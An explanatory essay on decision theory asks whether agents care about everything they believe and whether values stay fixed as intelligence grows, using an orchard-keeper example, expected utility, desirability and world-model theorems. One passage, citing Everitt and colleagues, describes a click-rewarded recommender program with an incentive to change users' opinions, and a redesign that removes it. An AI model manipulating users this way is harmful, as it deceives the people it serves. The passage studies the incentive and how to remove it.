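# Do agents care about everything they have beliefs about, and do their values survive growing intelligence?

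## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A person can know that the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years from Earth and not care whether the true distance is 2.5 million or 3 million. Much of what people believe is like that. They know the capital of Mongolia and the colour of a neighbour's front door, but would give up almost nothing to change either. The things they do care about, such as a child's health, are far fewer.

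Decision theorists and philosophers describe an agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions in the light of how it takes the world to be, by what it believes and what it cares about. If the list of beliefs can grow while the list of cares stands still, an agent could learn a great deal and go on wanting exactly what it wanted before. The argument for this, and for what follows from it, has five steps:

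1. Agents have beliefs about far more things than they care about.
2. So having a belief about something does not imply caring about it.
3. Growing more intelligent consists largely in coming to have more beliefs and better ones.
4. So an agent can grow more intelligent while its values stay the same.
5. So a sound theory of value, meaning an account of what an agent's values are and how they bear on its choices, should give the old verdicts in the old cases at every level of intelligence.

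Each step sounds modest, but steps 2, 4 and 5 all begin with "so", and only step 2 clearly follows from what precedes it. One belief about something the agent doesn't care about is enough to show that belief does not imply care. Step 4 needs further support, because the beliefs an agent gains as it becomes more intelligent might be of a special kind that does bring care with it. Step 5 needs still more support, because it moves from what can happen to an agent to what a theory ought to provide.

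### Belief and care

A belief is a state that represents how the world is. When the strength of a belief matters, a probability measures it. An agent cares about something, or values it, when it has a state that makes it prefer some ways the world could be over others.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of state that is. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, distinguish two accounts. On the "surface-account", valuing something just is having certain dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. On the "layer-account", valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable and causes those dispositions. Their example is Barak, who is so depressed that he no longer makes any effort for his partner Abby or feels much about her fortunes, but still sincerely says he values the partnership. He has stopped valuing it on the surface-account, but may value it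 as much as ever on the layer-account. The definition of care given above is closer to the layer-account, and so is the five-step argument. If care is only a pattern in what an agent does, new values are harder to distinguish from new beliefs, because new beliefs also change what the agent does.

The running example is an imaginary orchard keeper. The only thing she cares about for its own sake is whether a particular apple tree survives, but she knows about many other things, including the price of cider, the habits of beetles and the distance to Andromeda.

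Her care for the tree is terminal, which means she cares about it for its own sake. She also cares about rain, but only because it keeps the tree alive, so that care is instrumental. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of plastic, which people manufacture because it is useful, not because they love making it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, points out in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) that English blurs the distinction by using "want" for both. For example, a man wants his sister to live, and he also wants to give her the penicillin that will cure her.

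The claim that agents have beliefs about more things than they care about is easiest to defend when "care" means terminal care. Almost any fact could turn out to matter to the tree, so the keeper might care instrumentally about a great many things. Even so, some beliefs seem to be about things the agent doesn't care about even instrumentally. The philosopher Jane Friedman calls a subject "junk" for a person when having beliefs about it would serve none of that person's interests, and holds that people ought not to form such beliefs. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) reply with an example in *In Defense of Clutter*. You believe that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. While walking the dog, you happen to wonder whether your neighbour will take an umbrella, and you conclude that the answer is yes. The answer doesn't affect any of your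 interests, and they see nothing to criticise in your having reached it.

Friedman's defenders could say that merely asking a question gives you an interest in its answer. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues respond that "interest" would then have no connection to anything practical. Defining "interest" this broadly would also make the first step of the argument false by definition, but only by changing what that step is about. The dog walker, for example, has a question about the umbrella but no preference about whether there is one.

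### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The number does not measure pleasure. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers an agent who gives up some of her own good to reduce the pain of others. Someone who thinks rationality is selfish may find fault with her goals, but defining utility as pleasure or welfare would wrongly place the fault in how she chooses. Likewise, the keeper's utility depends on the tree itself, so she would refuse a pill that made her happily believe a dead tree was in leaf.

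She is rarely certain what her actions will lead to, so she has to weigh each outcome by its probability. The result is the expected utility of an action A:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

Here P(O | A) is the probability of outcome O if the agent does A, U(O) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ sums the products over all outcomes. On this theory, an ideally rational agent picks an action with the highest expected utility.

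Yudkowsky's own illustration has a sister with pneumonia who survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Put the apple tree in a drought and keep the odds. Let survival have utility 1 and death utility 0:

- Watering: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Not watering: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So she waters the tree. The next year she learns to test the soil and finds that the roots are standing in water. She now thinks the tree has a 0.2 chance if she waters it and a 0.6 chance if she leaves it alone, so she stops watering. Her instrumental care about watering has reversed, but she still values the two outcomes at 1 and 0.

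This is a small example of the argument's fourth step. Yudkowsky writes that instrumental value is "strictly dependent on beliefs-of-fact given a fixed utility function". The condition "given a fixed utility function" is important because the formula takes the utility function as an input and contains no rule for changing it. The arithmetic therefore shows that the idea of knowledge growing while values stay the same is coherent, but it cannot show that any real agent is built that way.

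The desirability of a proposition is the utility the agent expects if that proposition is true. For the keeper, "the roots are waterlogged" is less desirable than "the roots are sound". She doesn't mind how far away Andromeda is, in the precise sense that "Andromeda is 3 million light-years away" is as desirable to her as a proposition giving any other distance.

Some writers doubt that agents can be divided into beliefs and values at all. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* (2023), a dialogue between Mateusz Bagiński and Nora Ammann, Bagiński sets out the standard picture, in which evidence changes beliefs and mostly leaves preferences alone. Ammann objects that theorists infer an agent's preferences from its choices and then use those preferences to explain the same choices. She suspects that every change of belief is also a change of value, though often too small to show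 in behaviour. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* credits Vladimir Nesov with a more formal worry: two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability function and a utility function, and the two can be mixed until it is unclear which should be called "beliefs". If the division is that arbitrary, saying that an agent's beliefs changed and its values did not may only reflect how we chose to represent its preferences.

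### World models and ontologies

The keeper gets her probabilities from her world model, her internal account of how the world is and how it responds to her actions. It includes latent variables, which are quantities she infers but never observes directly, such as the moisture around the deepest roots.

An ontology is the set of kinds of things and distinctions that a world model uses. As a child, the keeper thought in terms of trees, thirst and sickness. After a botany course, she thinks in terms of cells, water pressure and fungal threads. Her new model may contain nothing labeled "tree", but her utility function is about a tree.

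Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* illustrates this difficulty with heat. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because heat had never existed, only moving particles. Or they could conclude that the moving particles are the heat, and go on valuing it. Arbital recommends the second response as a norm and leaves open what any given agent will do. Ontological change, in which an agent replaces one ontology with another as it learns, may well be the hardest case for the argument.

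There is also a dispute about what utilities attach to. In one common view, beliefs are probabilities distributed over complete possible worlds, and the utility function gives each world a number. Abram Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), calls this view "reductive utility" and argues against it while staying close to expected utility theory. The keeper has a tree and some opinions about what would kill it, but no list of complete worlds.

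### Which questions test which steps

| Step | Questions that test it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Beliefs outrun cares | Can an agent believe much and care about little? |
| 2. Belief does not imply care | Does having a belief require caring about something? Are beliefs and values separate parts of a mind? |
| 3. Intelligence is largely more and better belief | Why would an agent that cares about little learn about much? |
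| 4. Intelligence can grow while values stay the same | Does believing that something is good make an agent care about it? Would an agent keep its values as it grew more intelligent? What happens to values when the concepts they are stated in are replaced? |
| 5. A sound theory gives the old verdicts in the old cases | When does a theory of value add up to normality? |

The fourth step attracts the most questions because it gives opponents the most to dispute. *Superintelligence 9*, from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the "motivating belief objection" to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. According to this objection, certain true beliefs motivate any agent that comes to hold them. If an agent has more true beliefs the more intelligent it is, then a superintelligent agent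 must have some goals and cannot have others. The objection accepts that intelligence brings more true beliefs, but uses that premise to argue against the conclusion drawn from it.

### "It all adds up to normality"

The final step uses the slogan "it all adds up to normality", which LessWrong, the discussion site where the phrase caught on, traces to Egan (1992), *Quarantine*, a science fiction novel whose plot turns on a strange reading of quantum mechanics. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Quarantine Quotes*, the narrator says "The truth itself changes nothing" and reflects that the ground became no less solid when Rutherford showed atoms to be mostly empty space.

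The name "Egan's Law" appears in Yudkowsky (2008), *Living in Many Worlds*. Some of his readers were frightened by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly branches into copies. They wondered whether buckling a seat belt in one world made another self unbuckle it elsewhere. Yudkowsky answered that it did not, and that apples had not stopped falling when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. He argued that, with rare exceptions, a person should make the same choice whether an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening or happens in nine worlds out of ten.

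LessWrong describes the slogan's extension to ethics as a weaker principle, that moral theories generally ought to end up explaining why one should not eat babies. Arbital uses the term "moral normality", and says that someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is. One reason to expect the moral version to be weaker is that familiar moral verdicts are themselves judgements, and some have been bad ones, whereas anyone can check that apples still fall.

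Even in physics, the slogan can demand too much. The post *Adding up to normality* describes a strict reading, on which every true sentence of ordinary language must have a true counterpart in the new theory. The post suggests that this reading is incoherent, and contrasts it with the older rule of thumb that a theory should save the phenomena as far as it can. The fifth step needs only something close to the rule of thumb, provided it is clear which cases count as old.

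### Three things that could stay the same

"Unchanged" is ambiguous. It might describe the agent's values. At sixty, after studying botany, the keeper still wants the same tree to live as she did at six. The fourth step is only about this sense.

It might instead describe the verdicts that a theory of value gives in ordinary cases, such as "water the tree in a drought". A verdict can stay the same when values change, as when a keeper who comes to care about every tree in the orchard still waters this one in a drought. A verdict can also be lost without any change in values, if the theory lets the discovery that a tree is "only cells" cancel the reason for watering it. And some verdicts should change even though the values have not, as the soil test showed. An "old case" therefore has to be one in which the agent has learned nothing relevant to what it cares about. Otherwise, the fifth step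 would require the keeper to keep overwatering her tree.

Or it might describe the range of agents the theory applies to. Expected utility theory fits agents whose preferences are consistent in certain ways, and a six-year-old who loves the tree may not have such preferences, even if her love for it never changes. In their dialogue, Bagiński and Ammann separate a mild version of this complaint from a severe one. The mild version is that the theory fails while an agent is growing up but fits once it has grown. The severe version, which Ammann holds, is that the theory is inadequate throughout an agent's life, for the same reasons. One of her reasons is that agents keep meeting new kinds of things they have no attitude towards yet. Suppose somebody grafts a cutting from the keeper's tree onto a rootstock in another county, and then the old trunk dies. The formula requires a utility for that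 outcome, but the keeper may have no more idea at sixty than she had at six whether her tree has survived.

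## Can an agent believe much and care about little?

The mathematics of belief and utility allows an agent to have beliefs about many things and care about few of them. Suppose the orchard keeper has opinions about n yes-or-no facts, such as whether the tree survives, whether cider sells well this year and whether a certain star is blue. A possible world settles every one of these facts, so there are 2^n worlds. Ten facts give 1,024 worlds, and thirty give more than a billion. Her probability function assigns a probability to each world, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so it has 2^n − 1 free parameters. Her utility function can be much simpler. It could assign 1 to every world in which the tree survives and 0 to every other world, however large n becomes.

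With utilities like these, the expected utility of an action is the probability that the tree survives if she takes it. Her other beliefs can affect her choices only by affecting that probability.

Now suppose she notices something she had never considered, such as whether the beetles in the bark have spots. Each old world splits into a spotted version and a plain one, so the number of worlds doubles. Both new worlds can keep the utility of the old one. She can repeat this indefinitely, assigning probabilities to more and more worlds while her utility function still takes only two values. She could also come to care about spots, which would be consistent with the mathematics too. Like the watering sums, the construction proves only that an agent can form new beliefs without coming to care about more things.

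Programmers who write planning software often make a similar assumption. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that the reward for being in a state often depends on only some of its features. This is weak evidence about minds, because the programmer chooses the reward, partly for convenience.

Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory is built on a distinction between what an agent has beliefs about and what she cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Savage's agent has beliefs about states, which are features of the world outside her control, and desires about outcomes, which are the good or bad things that matter to her. An outcome has to include everything that affects how good it is, so someone who likes lemonade better on hot days needs "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" as separate outcomes. The keeper needs only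 "tree alive" and "tree dead", however many states she distinguishes.

Although she cares only about the tree, her choices can reveal her beliefs about other things. If someone offers her a choice between the tree surviving if the star is blue and the tree surviving if it isn't, her preference shows whether she thinks the star is more likely to be blue or not. But nobody could fulfill such an offer. Savage's theory requires her to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones like these.

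### Desirability

In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out a framework that avoids this. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, beliefs and desires are about the same things, namely propositions. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, the ones in which it is true. Its desirability is the average utility of those worlds, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true:

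V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × U(w)

The sum runs over all worlds w. An action is a proposition that the agent can make true, but the ranking covers much more than actions. Jeffrey writes in *Decision* that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even though you know you can't affect the weather.

Whether a proposition matters to the keeper depends on the difference between its desirability and that of its negation, V(A) − V(not A). Every proposition with a probability above zero gets a desirability, so in a thin sense she evaluates everything she thinks possible, even things she doesn't care about. Suppose the tree has a 0.75 chance of surviving and the star's colour has nothing to do with it. Then "the star is blue" and "the star is not blue" both have a desirability of 0.75, which reflects only her general outlook for the tree. The difference is zero, so the star's colour doesn't matter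 to her.

This is easier to see on a scale where a tautology, a statement true in every world, has a desirability of 0. Jeffrey often used such a scale, according to one commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that recommends the framework. Good news is then positive, bad news is negative, and the star's colour scores 0 either way.

The formula above is a simplified version for a finite list of worlds. Jeffrey's equation divides a proposition into any set of mutually exclusive cases and averages their desirabilities, so it never requires a complete world. This is part of what attracts Abram Demski to the framework, for reasons to do with changing ontologies. Bolker proved that preferences fit the framework if they meet certain conditions, including being complete, transitive and continuous. Another condition, "averaging", is that when A and B cannot both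 be true, "A or B" never ranks above both or below both. The theorem also assumes that every proposition can be split further, for example by how some coin would land if someone tossed it. A finite list of facts doesn't satisfy that assumption, but the arithmetic still works.

The desirability of a proposition with zero probability is undefined. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this as an advantage, since an agent shouldn't have to rank things she is sure cannot happen. But if the keeper is certain that her tree is alive today, "the tree is dead today" drops out of her ranking, and we can't calculate a difference in desirability, even though she obviously still cares. This happens because desirability measures how good a piece of news would be, and something she already knows for certain isn't news. To tell whether she cares about the tree terminally, we have to check whether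 her utility function gives different numbers to worlds that differ only in whether the tree is alive today.

### Rain, a star and a barometer

Suppose the tree survives with probability 0.9 if rainfall is high and 0.6 if it is low, and the keeper thinks the two are equally likely. The tree's overall chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. High rainfall has a desirability of 0.9 and low rainfall 0.6, so she prefers high rainfall by 0.3. She doesn't care about rain terminally, because a living tree has the same utility in a dry world as in a wet one.

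She also owns a barometer. It points to "wet" 80 per cent of the time when high rainfall is coming and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. If it points to "wet", the chance of high rainfall rises to 0.8, and if it points to "dry", the chance falls to 0.2. So:

- V(wet reading) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84
- V(dry reading) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

The difference is 0.18, more than half the difference that rain itself makes. But if she opens the case and pushes the needle to "wet", the chance of rain stays at 0.5, so the tree's chance stays at 0.75.

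| Fact | Does it change utility by itself? | Difference when she learns it | Difference if she could set it | Her attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tree survives | Yes | 1 | 1 | Terminal care |
| Rainfall is high | No | 0.3 | 0.3 | Instrumental care |
| The barometer points to "wet" | No | 0.18 | 0 | Mere good news |
| The star is blue | No | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

These figures assume that she cannot act on the reading. If she could water the tree when the needle pointed to "dry", a working barometer would be worth having because it would improve her decision.

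As with the soil test, her instrumental cares and what counts as good news can change while her utilities stay the same. If she installs a pump that gives the tree a 0.9 chance in any weather, rain matters by 0 and the barometer's reading is no longer good or bad news. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, makes the general point that desirabilities shift with probabilities, and that looking at maximally specific propositions factors out the agent's beliefs. The pump also fits a test from the philosopher Robbie Kubala's *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (2017): if we value something only instrumentally, we would give it up without a sense of loss once we could get its benefits another way.

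Jeffrey's own example of mere news is a smoker who believes a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to consider in the 1950s, that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but she thinks the gene explains the link. In Jeffrey's numbers, she sees a 0.3 chance that she has the bad version of the gene. People with the bad version have a 0.2 chance of cancer, and 90 per cent of them keep smoking. People with the good version have a 0.01 chance, and half of them keep smoking. Her chance of cancer is therefore about 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits. But once she knows which version she has, quitting makes no difference to the risk, so on this hypothesis continuing to smoke is bad news about her health but does not harm it.

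Causal decision theorists say an agent should choose the act she expects to improve the world, while evidential decision theorists say she should choose the act that would be the best news. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes the causal theorists' complaint that evidential theory favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse. Both camps agree about the keeper's barometer, because a needle she has pushed herself is no longer evidence of rain. They can disagree when the choice itself is evidence of something it doesn't cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* imagines psychological twins who must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but if one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will too. Whether a twin has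 a reason to cooperate then depends on whether news alone can be a reason for acting.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) quotes the definition of an older test for whether something is worth changing. The "value of control" of an uncertain quantity is the most a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control it in the best way. The keeper, who can't make rain herself, would pay the wizard for it but would pay nothing to have the needle moved.

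*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns this test into a rule about diagrams in which an arrow runs from each fact to whatever it directly causes. In the paper's models with a single decision, a fact can be worth controlling only if a chain of arrows leads from it to the agent's utility, after removing any observations that are useless for the decision. The agent has an incentive to use its decision to control the fact only if the chain also runs from the decision through the fact. So rain is worth controlling, but the keeper has no incentive to use her decisions to control it while they cannot affect the weather.

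Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a program that recommends posts and earns reward when a user clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the program has an incentive to change those opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects its reward. The redesigned program could have just as much information about how posts change opinions, but its new objective removes the incentive to act on that information.

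The difference measure works better as a test of whether a fact matters to an agent, given everything else she believes, than as a definition of the English word "want". In 2007 Schwarz was sympathetic to roughly the idea that a person desires something if the worlds where it is true are better on average, by that person's standards, than the worlds where it is false. *Blumberg and Hawthorne on weakening desire*, also by Schwarz, discusses an objection. If Bill wants Ann to come to a party and wants Carol to come, it seems to follow that he wants Ann or Carol to come, but on this definition it doesn't follow. Suppose the four possible guest lists are equally likely, and that Bill's utility is 10 if both women come, 7 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Ann's coming has a desirability of 5, against 3.5 for her staying away, and the same is true of Carol, so by the definition Bill wants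 each of them to come. But the desirability of at least one of them coming is about 3.3, against 7 for neither, so by the definition he doesn't want Ann or Carol to come.

### Is anything exactly irrelevant?

The zero in the star's row may seem too exact. The star's colour might affect which astronomer gets a grant, and that astronomer might buy cider, the sales of which pay for the keeper's fertiliser. Almost any two facts are connected in some such way. If tiny connections count, the keeper cares instrumentally about nearly everything, and indifference is never exact.

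Research on planning programs supports a good part of this objection. Koller and Parr (2013), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, study Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves from state to state and collects rewards. The long-run value of a state s under a fixed way of acting is

Value(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) × Value(s′)

R(s) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving next to state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward depends only on the tree's health. Tomorrow's health depends on today's soil moisture, so today's value depends on soil moisture too. Looking one day further ahead adds rainfall, and looking further still adds whatever affects rainfall. Koller and Parr write that, in general, the value comes to depend on every variable that influences a reward, even indirectly. *Efficient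 Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) makes the same point about a network of machines. Each machine's reward depends only on that machine, but even in trivial problems there is no guarantee that the long-run value keeps this simple structure.

This objection does not change what the agent terminally cares about. Even when the agent looks ahead, its reward function R still depends on one variable, just as the keeper's utility function still depends only on the tree.

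For instrumental care, the objection is right about many of the small connections and wrong about others. Some connections leave the average unchanged. A different grower might value each apple equally. If a new fertiliser turns a certain harvest of 100 apples into an even chance of 50 or 150, it affects the harvest but not its expected size, so the grower's expected utility stays the same. Everitt and colleagues state formally that a path between a fact and an agent's utility shows only that the two may be dependent, not that the expected utility changes. This reply is less useful for the keeper, because she assigns only two utilities, so any fact that changes the probability of survival also changes her expected utility.

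A better reply is that desirability depends on the keeper's own probabilities. If she treats the star's colour and the tree's survival as independent, she is exactly indifferent to the colour, whatever the true connections are. But as she learns more about astronomers and the cider trade, she may discover links she had missed, and some desirabilities that were zero will become very slightly positive or negative. Growing knowledge can therefore make an agent care instrumentally, to a tiny degree, about more and more things. This is one more reason to read the argument's first step as a claim about terminal care.

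In practice the tiny numbers rarely matter. Koller and Parr also report that planners can often approximate the value function well by adding up simpler functions, each of which refers to only a few variables. The keeper also has reason to ignore a connection that changes the tree's chance by one in a trillion, because spending a minute thinking about it would probably harm the tree more by taking that minute away from its care.

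### Square dancing

So far "care" has meant a difference in utility, but people usually mean something richer when they talk about what they value. For the philosopher Agnes Callard, valuing something involves being disposed to believe that it is valuable, to want things in connection with it, and to have feelings about it, such as a sense of loss. She has only the belief about square dancing. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, she tells the economist Robin Hanson that she thinks square dancing is valuable and is glad the world contains it, but has no interest in it.

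This shows that someone can believe a thing is valuable without valuing it in Callard's sense. But she may still care about square dancing in the thinner sense used here. If she is glad that the world contains it, she presumably prefers a world with square dancing to an otherwise identical world without it, and that preference is a small terminal care. A clearer example would be someone who agreed that square dancing was valuable but would do nothing to save it and feel no regret if it disappeared.

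Kubala explains why cases like Callard's should be common. Valuing something takes emotion and motivation, which people have in limited amounts, but they can in principle judge any number of things valuable. A person might sincerely rate a thousand art forms as worthwhile, but could hardly be disappointed by every cancelled performance in all of them. The two-valued utility function showed only that an agent could believe much and care about little, while Kubala's point is a reason to expect this of human beings, at least when caring means being emotionally invested.

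Kubala also argues that people can value things they don't believe are valuable. For example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but while living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup he gets caught up in the football. He follows the matches, feels frustrated when Spain score in the final and thinks his frustration is appropriate. He still says no when asked whether football is a worthy pursuit. A critic could say that Rafael must believe deep down that football is valuable, but Kubala replies that the only evidence for this belief would be the feelings and motives it is supposed to explain. If Kubala is right, a list of everything a person believes to be good could still leave out some of what that person cares about.

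Attention is another unreliable guide to what someone cares about. Someone may believe a report of a flood in a distant country, agree that it is terrible and not think about it again all week. The people in the flood seem hazy, and it is hard to know what would help them. A visit to the flooded town could change how that person behaves for years, even if it added almost nothing to the facts in the report. The visit may have created a new care, or it may have made an existing one vivid enough to act on. A choice that requires no effort or sacrifice could help to tell these apart. If, before the visit, the person would have pressed a button to prevent the flood, then they already cared about the people there, and their lack of attention had hidden it.

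## Why would an agent that cares about little learn about much?

The orchard keeper cares terminally about one tree. The mathematics allows her to have beliefs about that tree alone, but to look after it well she has to know about much else, including the fungi that can kill it, the sprays that can save it, and what those sprays cost.

### What a free test is worth

Suppose the tree has a fatal disease with probability 0.3. A healthy tree is worth 100 to her and a dead one 0. Spraying is certain to save the tree but costs 20. She minds the cost even if the tree is the only thing she terminally cares about, because she would otherwise spend the money on protecting it in other ways.

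If she sprays, she gets 80 whether or not the tree is diseased. If she doesn't, she expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. So she sprays, and her best choice is worth 80.

Now someone offers her a free test that is never wrong. If it finds the disease, she will spray and get 80. If it doesn't, she will leave the tree alone and get 100. Before she sees the result, she expects 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94, so the test is worth 14 to her.

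The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information of this kind never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sketches the proof and traces forerunners of it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The idea is easy to see if we multiply each of the keeper's payoffs by the probability of the test result that goes with it:

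| | Test finds disease | Test finds no disease | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spray | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Don't spray | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Without the test, she has to pick a whole row, and the better row totals 80. With the test, she can pick the larger number in each column, which gives 24 + 70 = 94. Picking column by column can't do worse, since she could still pick the same row in every column. The same reasoning works for any number of actions and results, and for tests that make mistakes.

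The gain is above zero only if the information might change what she does. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time, for diseased and healthy trees alike, is worth 10.2 to her. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because even if it finds no disease, the probability of disease falls only to about 0.22, and she should spray whenever it is above 0.2. For the same reason, a perfect test is worth most (16) when the probability of disease is 0.2, where spraying and not spraying are equally good. At 0.5 she is more uncertain about the disease, but the test is worth only 10 because she already has a strong reason to spray.

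Good's proof doesn't depend on what the utilities are about, so it applies to an agent with one terminal care as much as to an agent with thousands. It also explains why an agent with only one might read widely. The keeper can't tell in advance which facts about soil chemistry or the cider trade will change a decision about the tree. If learning a fact took no time or effort, even a small chance of changing a decision would make it worth learning. But reading takes time, so she has no reason to spend an afternoon on the colour of a star unless she thinks it might bear on the tree.

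The theorem has exceptions. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that looking at something must not disturb it. His example comes from a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. The agent must also expect to learn from the result and then choose well, and the proof assumes a decision theory like Savage's.

The theorem can fail in Jeffrey's theory, which supplied the measure of desirability used for the barometer. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. An evidential decision theorist takes just the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the $1,000,000. She would refuse a free look inside before choosing,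 because after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

Ahmed and Salow conclude in *Don't Look Now* that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, given plausible decision theories for them. None of this affects the keeper's test, because her probabilities are exact and the fungus isn't trying to predict her.

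### One goal in many environments

Good's theorem shows that learning is useful, but not that successful agents must have learned anything, since an agent might do well by luck or habit. A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is summarized by the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But the "model" it guarantees can be trivial, since even a regulator that does the same thing in every state can qualify.

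Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a more informative result about an agent with one fixed utility function that must cope with many environments. They use causal diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues. The agent makes one decision, which affects its utility but no other variable in the diagram. Someone then changes the environment, perhaps by curing a disease or altering the rainfall, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to choose well without practice in the new environment.

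They show that, for almost all such tasks, an observer who knew the agent's utility function and its best choices under every change of this kind could work out which causes of its utility affect which others, and with what probabilities. If the agent's choices fall slightly short of the best, the observer's answer contains an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The keeper's spraying shows how a choice can reveal a belief. Suppose a neighbour may cure the tree overnight, with a probability q that the keeper knows. The chance that the tree is still diseased in the morning is 0.3 × (1 − q), and spraying makes sense only if that chance is above 0.2. So she should stop spraying once q passes one third. An observer who knew her utilities and saw her switch at that point could calculate her original probability of disease as 0.2 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 0.3. Richens and Everitt's proof uses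 mixtures of changes like this one, and finds the exact mixture at which the best choice changes.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment. To sort the patients by risk without trial and error, the doctor has to know things like how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

This theorem is good support for the claim that agents have beliefs about more than they care about, because the utility function stays the same while the agent's circumstances vary. Even an agent that cares about one thing needs a broad model to handle that variation. But the model only has to cover causes of its utility. If the star's colour has no effect on the tree, the theorem doesn't require the keeper to have any beliefs about it. The words "almost all" allow for rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes only the spread of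 the utilities, as the risky fertiliser did, and so doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

The proof assumes an agent that copes with every possible change to every variable, which no real agent does. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. They also expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but the proof doesn't cover those decisions.

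### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability. The agent receives a goal as an instruction and acts on it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

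The theorem is that the agent's policy, meaning its complete pattern of responses to situations and goals, determines an estimate of every one of those transition probabilities. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) must contain an accurate model if it can keep that up over long enough sequences. Its error is at most about 0.03 when n is 5,001.

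The proof uses a kind of bet. Suppose a graft takes with some unknown probability. We ask the agent to make 20 grafts and to commit in advance to either "at most k will take" or "more than k will take". A competent agent commits to the more likely result. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 11 and "at most k" from 12 upwards, the probability that a graft takes is about 0.6. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, an observer can recover the whole environment.

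Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

A second theorem in the paper covers agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can be optimal for every goal about the very next state even though its policy carries no information about the transition probabilities. So this argument for broad knowledge depends on the agent planning ahead as well as having a variety of tasks.

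*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. It also shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough.

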